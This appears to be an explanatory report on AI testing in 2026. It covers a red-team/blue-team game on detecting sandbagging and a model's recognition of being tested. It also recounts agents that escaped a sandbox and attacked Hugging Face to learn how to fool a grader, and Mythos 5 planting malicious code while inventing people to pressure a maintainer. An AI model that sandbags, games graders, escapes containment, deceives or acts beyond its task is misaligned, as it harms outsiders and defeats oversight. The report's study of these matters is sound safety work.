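A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger, a technique called password-locking. By using the trigger, the red team could prove that these models still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on capture-the-flag tasks. The other three were decoys that performed normally. To mislead the investigators, the red team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages.

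A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It didn't know how the red team had made the models, but it could compare each with a weaker model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three decoys was sandbagging, and it named Cedar as the only model fit for release.

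In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few worked examples. It caught Cedar and cleared one decoy, but wrongly cleared Oak. Overall it judged two of the five models correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, but they tried sandbagging probes, fuzzing and sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

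| Method | What the investigators do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Look for mistakes that seem deliberate | Missed Cedar and raised suspicion of decoys |
| Prompting | Try many prompts and look for surprising gains | Decoys often gained as much |
| User personas | Have the model predict a user's messages | Unreliable |
| Deception probes | Look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Pointed to Cedar, but gave false alarms |
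| Sandbagging probes | Look for signs of deliberate underperformance there | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing | Add noise to the internal activity | Ambiguous |
| Sparse autoencoders | Break the internal activity into interpretable features | Some promising leads |
| Training on the same test | Train on one correct example | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers |
| Training on a different test | Train on one example from elsewhere | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
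| Training against refusals | Train the model to stop refusing | No effect |

The first three methods were the least useful, but they are usually the only ones outside evaluators can apply, because the others need access to the model's internal activity or the ability to train it.

Training on one correct example from the test was the clear success, but it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Some decoys also improved, one by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. The gain can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Later analysis showed that training would have raised Oak's score on capture-the-flag tasks by about 35 points, while the secret trigger raised it by only 13.

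The final score somewhat understates how well the methods worked, because the blue team ran out of time. It never trained Oak on a capture-the-flag example and never trained one of the decoys at all. Taylor and colleagues think doing both would probably have corrected two of the three remaining mistakes. In an easier practice round, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers without accusing any decoy. With so few models and a single blue team, these results don't give a reliable detection rate.

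It is also unclear how well the results apply to a model that decides for itself to hold back. Such a model might be easier to catch because it would have to work out when and how to underperform, perhaps in its written reasoning. But it could resist the training that worked so well on Cedar and Oak.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely train models on examples from a test before relying on a low score. Developers can do this without proving that the model was sandbagging. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that the training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where a perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. In the auditing game, the examples came from a stronger model. A developer testing its most capable model has no stronger one to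 use, so people would have to write the examples. For the most dangerous tasks, there may be nobody who is able to write them or who should.

### What Astra did when told to hold back

Taylor and colleagues had to train models to sandbag (deliberately underperform), but OpenAI got Astra to do it just by telling it to. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol gave more wrong answers when told to, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. On an internal software engineering test, only Astra held back when told to. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

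This result doesn't show that Astra holds back without being told to, and OpenAI reports no cases of this. But the monitors would probably have missed some cases if there were any, so the lack of reports is less reassuring.

Sandbagging is most dangerous where a decision depends on a low score. Astra scored 55.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. If it was sandbagging, its true ability is higher still, and OpenAI's decision to treat it as High in biology stands. Sandbagging could more easily undermine OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology, because that conclusion relies on Astra scoring below the thresholds on four tests of biological design and prediction. OpenAI says it used prompts and scaffolds to get the model's best performance, and acknowledges that fine-tuning might reveal more. The four tests have measurable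 right answers, so fine-tuning Astra on a few examples would be a practical way to check for sandbagging.

Refusals also lower scores, but evaluators can see and count them. On a test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The warning line is 80%, so whether Astra crosses it depends on how OpenAI treats about 16 questions. Using the higher figure is cautious, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. Evaluators can't correct for sandbagging in a similar way unless they know which wrong answers were deliberate.

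### How often models recognise a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated Astra for OpenAI before release. Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rates are lower when the test looks more like ordinary work. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed recognition in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude any recognition that a model doesn't write down.

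Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it recognises a test without writing so. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behaviour audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, recognising a test appeared to influence a choice the model made, according to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

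OpenAI found that Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in the replayed coding tasks. When it excluded tasks in which either model wrote about being tested, the reduction was about 57%. So the models' written awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better record, though unwritten awareness could.

Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to results quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common, especially going along with harmful instructions, and other results changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, or that considering whether it is in a test may help it spot misuse, in which case the suppression would weaken that ability. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet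 5 could largely tell tests from real use, and that this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

A small experiment from November, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), found a larger effect. It gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and the figures come from a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a low rate of cheating in tests will be weak evidence of how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

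These experiments all measured how well models behave, not what they can do. The difference matters because knowing that it is in a test lets a model sandbag but doesn't give it a reason to, so it can still try its best. Awareness could even make a capability score more accurate if the model cheats less when it recognises the test, as Fable 5.2 did. But a model that recognises a public benchmark might look for the published answers. Evaluators could find out which effect is larger by running the same capability test with and without such a line in the prompt.

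Test recognition already makes evaluators less willing to draw conclusions from good behaviour. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that low rates like Astra's were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the test and Apollo had only three days for testing.

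AISI had a similar difficulty with a worse result when it gave Astra simulated security exercises in which the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited using it more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so AISI couldn't tell whether it would also attack real systems. AISI was still reluctant to dismiss the attacks, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

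## Cyber tests that reached real targets in July 2026

Two cyber tests reached real targets in July 2026, before AISI's simulated exercises with Astra. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, run by AISI, models tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. Both tests were meant to measure how dangerous a model could be, but running them put outsiders at risk.

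### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a run of ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found ways to leave each other messages on this service and to reach the internet through it.

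Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

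The agents divided the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results, however long it ran. A test that scores agents one at a time would therefore have underestimated what these models could do together.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained access to OpenAI's own research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side three days later.

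### Why they attacked

In July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's first explanation, that the models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test solution. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to reject strings obtained by cheating.

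The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version never checked how they had found the string, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Their motive still matters for test design, because hiding the answers better would not have removed it.

Many of the agents also had tasks that they couldn't solve and could pass only by illegitimate methods. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

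Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined quickly and a few refused.

The numbers of agents and messages come from logs that cover most of the activity. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, because the investigators had six days on site and could examine only the period OpenAI chose. There was too much text for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and they caught it making errors. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although the cases the investigators found were small tests.

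### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the internal software service. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed before the people leading the response understood what the agents had been doing.

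OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and quarantined the internal model. It now requires monitoring whenever models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

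California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The signals from May and June support the claim that OpenAI could have expected agents to escape their sandboxes. It is less clear that the company could have foreseen an attack on another firm, since the agents relied partly on previously unknown software flaws. But OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

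### AISI's test with an open internet connection

AISI was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It had given the agents internet access, so they could reach real targets without breaking out of the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
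|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had lasted up to three days.

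Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would take such actions in general.

Two of AISI's choices made the incident possible, and both were common practice among evaluators. It allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off to measure the models' full ability.

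Other causes were mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it seem that the agent couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with alignment training (training to act as people intend) didn't need that instruction. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

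### What the October follow-up found

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. Researchers at AISI tested whether this explained its behaviour (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, October 2026). They restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code, using a simulator to supply all the responses so that nothing reached the internet. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

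After about four edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section prohibiting attacks reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. The true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, so a clear prohibition helps a great deal but can't be the only protection.

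The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human developers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards finishing the task too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm that.

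Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
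| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low rates at the bottom of the table have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. But they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion.

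### How much faulty test design explains

Some observers hold the evaluators mostly responsible. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* argues that models don't necessarily go rogue by themselves, but such tests can easily set them up to run an attack. A lot of evidence supports this. OpenAI and AISI both gave agents tasks that were impossible or looked impossible. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

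Four incidents at Anthropic fit this explanation even better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cyber tests, all built by one outside partner, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, so it had at least been misinformed when it attacked real targets. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

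Test design can't fully explain this behavior. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 sometimes went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. The other models worked under the same general conditions and stayed within the rules, except in one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The faulty instructions might have affected Mythos 5 more than the other models, but that wouldn't explain why it kept attacking in the October experiments after reading that the maintainer was real. Ordinary users also write unclear instructions and set impossible tasks, so models need to be safe under those conditions too.

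### Realism against containment

Most of the features that made these tests dangerous also make capability estimates accurate. Evaluators switch off safeguards, allow large budgets and set tasks that models may be unable to solve. OpenAI found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were using an extremely large amount of reasoning. Models are also most likely to cheat on the hardest tasks.

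Cutting off the internet is the simplest protection, and its drawbacks depend on what the test is for. If agents only need to download tools, evaluators can install the tools in advance or allow a short list of sites. If the test measures how well a model can research a target online, a closed network will underestimate that ability. Simulating the internet avoids some of this problem, but capable models may notice the simulation. In 89% of runs in the October scenarios, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

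Evaluators could instead keep the environment realistic, monitor it closely and stop any run that goes wrong. But a monitor may flag a problem too late, or miss it because the model gives a plausible justification. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

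AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume "most evaluation activity", with more work to come. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

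The pause was justified, but AISI's highest-risk tests were still on hold when OpenAI released Astra in September. Unsafe testing can harm outsiders directly, and the pause that follows can leave evaluators without evidence when a new model is released.

### Harm before release

Misuse by customers generally begins when a developer releases a model, but a model that acts outside its task can do harm before release, as soon as it has tools and a way to reach other computers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would never have had a launch review, because OpenAI had no plans to launch it. Agents had started leaving each other messages during training on 12 May, about two months before the attack.

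OpenAI's framework did not fit this case well, because it requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The new monitoring rule partly corrects this by starting at Sol's level.

Some customers already had the model involved in AISI's incident. AISI stresses that its test conditions differed from the public's normal use of frontier models, and that it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited users get Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. If an invited user gave the model internet access and a hard security task, the conditions would be fairly close to those of AISI's test.

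Governments were still setting up their own tests. A week after AISI stopped its runs, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had settled its testing framework. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have fallen behind.

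Evaluators who test a model earlier must decide how securely to contain it before the test has shown how capable it is. They can start on a closed network with short runs, assume that the new model is more capable than the last, and relax the controls only when a question requires it. This takes longer and may underestimate the model at first, but it follows the principle AISI (2026) adopted after its investigation, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

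## Government testing before release

Neither AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to demand an unreleased model. Both rely on voluntary agreements, so developers decide when testing starts and which version the testers get. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026.

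Governments can contribute knowledge that companies lack. Anthropic, for example, had doubts about its higher biological threshold partly because it had no access to restricted information about state weapons programmes. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the May agreements let officials from across the US government test models through a CAISI task force, including in classified settings.

### What outside testers receive

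Outside testers usually get access to a model for days or weeks. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. AISI needs one to two weeks for automated tests, including quality checks and a write-up. US rules from June 2026 allow the government up to 30 days. That is long enough for cyber ranges and expert red-teaming, but not for a trial like Active Site's, in which novices did laboratory work for eight weeks.

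Testers may also get a different version from the one people end up using. AISI ran its pre-deployment tests of Claude Mythos Preview on a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic's partners later used.

Whether testers get a model with its safeguards on or off depends on the developer's cooperation. For its comparisons in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used US models with system-level safeguards disabled. Testers need a version with the safeguards on to judge how well they work. According to GovConWire, Anthropic has promised US agencies earlier access to test both its models and their safeguards, with help from its technical staff.

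### How US policy changed in 2026

The Trump administration had scrapped AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome, but it changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. On 2 June the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The benchmark doesn't cover biology or persuasion. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

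CAISI had no role in the order, as Axios noted. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). It still published assessments of two Chinese models in July.

The government then showed that it could restrict a model without a licensing law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The government was concerned about safeguards rather than a new capability. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the problem as a possible way around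 Fable 5's limits on cyber tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the order was proportionate.

Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release about twelve days later.

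The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, and that developers will comply with "voluntary" requests because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticises the president, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime".

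A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already said that the department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The critics are right that the government has leverage over releases, but that leverage comes from export controls, and developers still have no formal duty to submit a model for testing.

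### What the public can and can't see

The US administration finalised its cyber tests at the start of August. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that a White House official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The next day, officials told a handful of companies that the government would not publish the testing framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

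The public knows which agencies run the process and how long they can keep a model, but not what the tests contain, what score makes a model "covered" or how any model did. Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training models on them and attackers from learning from them. But it also means outsiders can't tell if a model's scores are too low because the NSA set too small a token budget or used poor tools.

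The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners and have federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the assessments. These checks would take more time and money, but they would catch some errors without revealing the tasks.

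The White House Accord adds a different kind of check through voluntary company commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. In December, they set deadlines for the commitments, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

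None of the dated commitments requires a capability test or a delay to a release, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Auditors could still do useful work, such as checking whether a company followed its own framework, but that depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

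### Which country tests first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the administration made the request because it wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

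The security argument has some merit. Anyone who has a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software can learn of those flaws, and even a close ally might prefer to keep some of them secret. But AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023 and publishes much of what it finds, while the NSA's tests are new and classified. Delaying AISI removes one of the few checks on the American results.

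Testing in sequence also takes longer. If a US review took the full 30 days and AISI then needed two weeks, testing would take about six weeks, more than half of the eleven weeks between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The agencies could avoid most of the extra time by testing simultaneously.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December AISI published results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which suggests that cooperation with OpenAI had continued or resumed. But the episode showed that AISI can lose early access at another government's request, even when developers are willing to grant it.

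### What the law requires

The United States has no federal law on how developers must test frontier models. In June, Representative Lori Trahan said no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something goes wrong, as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The binding duties come from the European Union and individual states.

| Rules | Tests | Publication | Independent audit | Halt |
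|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| California, SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | Framework, and a report with each new model | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Framework | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Framework | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |

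The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it spells out duties in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them whether or not they sign the code. A signatory must use independent outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable by criteria it wrote itself, and otherwise may have to restrict the model or keep it off the market. However, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model under the Act.

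California's law, in force since January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, and government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

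SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable, though it doesn't let California stop a release. If a company's framework commits it to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards, releasing that model breaks the law. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks were already full of phrases such as "may consider", which a company can hardly violate.

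New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits are still more than a year away, and they will miss many launches because developers release new models every couple of months.

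### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

US restrictions and state laws have little effect on a foreign developer that publishes a model's parameters. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. They had a week to test the model, and they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. They also had no power to delay the release of the parameters.

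UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The table also includes GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier.

| Model | Average steps reached, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | Not stated |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws, it never ran an attacker's own code, while the best models did so for about 20 flaws on average. The safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, though users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. Moonshot later released the parameters under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3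 Completes Simulated Network Attack*.

The average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 reached, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. This fits the lag of four to seven months that AISI had estimated from other models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. On the simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, but AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has few networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6.

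The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. An attacker could also make up some of the difference in ability by running the open models more often, because they were cheaper. A full-length run on one of AISI's networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

### What holding back a model can buy

Suppose a developer gives a new model only to vetted defenders, who use it to find and fix flaws. Their head start ends when the developer releases the model, a rival releases one that is equally capable, or an open-weight model catches up, whichever happens soonest:

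W = min(h, r, L)

Here W is the head start in months, h is how long the developer holds the model back, r is the time until a rival matches it, and L is the open-weight lag. Thirty days of restricted access gives a head start of at most one month. Holding the model back for a year gives no more than four to seven months if AISI's estimate of L applies, and r may be shorter than L. GPT-5.5 matched the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within weeks. However, a rival's model with good safeguards helps attackers less than an open-weight model does.

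If defenders need three months to find and fix the most serious flaws, they had three to seven months to spare when open-weight models took six to ten months to catch up. Now that the lag has narrowed to four to seven months, they have one to four. Withholding a model might slow its open-weight competitors if their developers would have trained on its outputs, but otherwise it doesn't delay them.

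Restrictions also bring no benefit if they keep defenders from using the models. During the export controls in June, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for its vetted users as well as Fable 5 for the public, so for 18 days nobody outside the company could use either model to find flaws.

To make good use of the time gained when a developer holds back a model, the June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it in July. Once an organisation has installed a patch, an attacker can't use that flaw against it, even with an open-weight model as capable as the one held back.

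## Should continuous testing replace the launch review?

Holding back a model for a few months helps only if somebody knows what the model can do, and that knowledge goes out of date. Some evaluators and developers therefore want testing to continue throughout a model's life instead of peaking just before launch. Their argument has four steps:

1. A launch review measures one version of a model, with one computing budget and the tools available that month.
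2. The version, the budget and the tools all change after release.
3. Some risks arise before release, while the developer is training the model or using it internally.
4. Developers and governments therefore need to test repeatedly, both before and after the launch review.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview covered a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic's partners used. A larger token budget lengthened another model's time horizon about sixfold without any change to the model. New models would take a year to gain that much at the rate AISI estimated in February.

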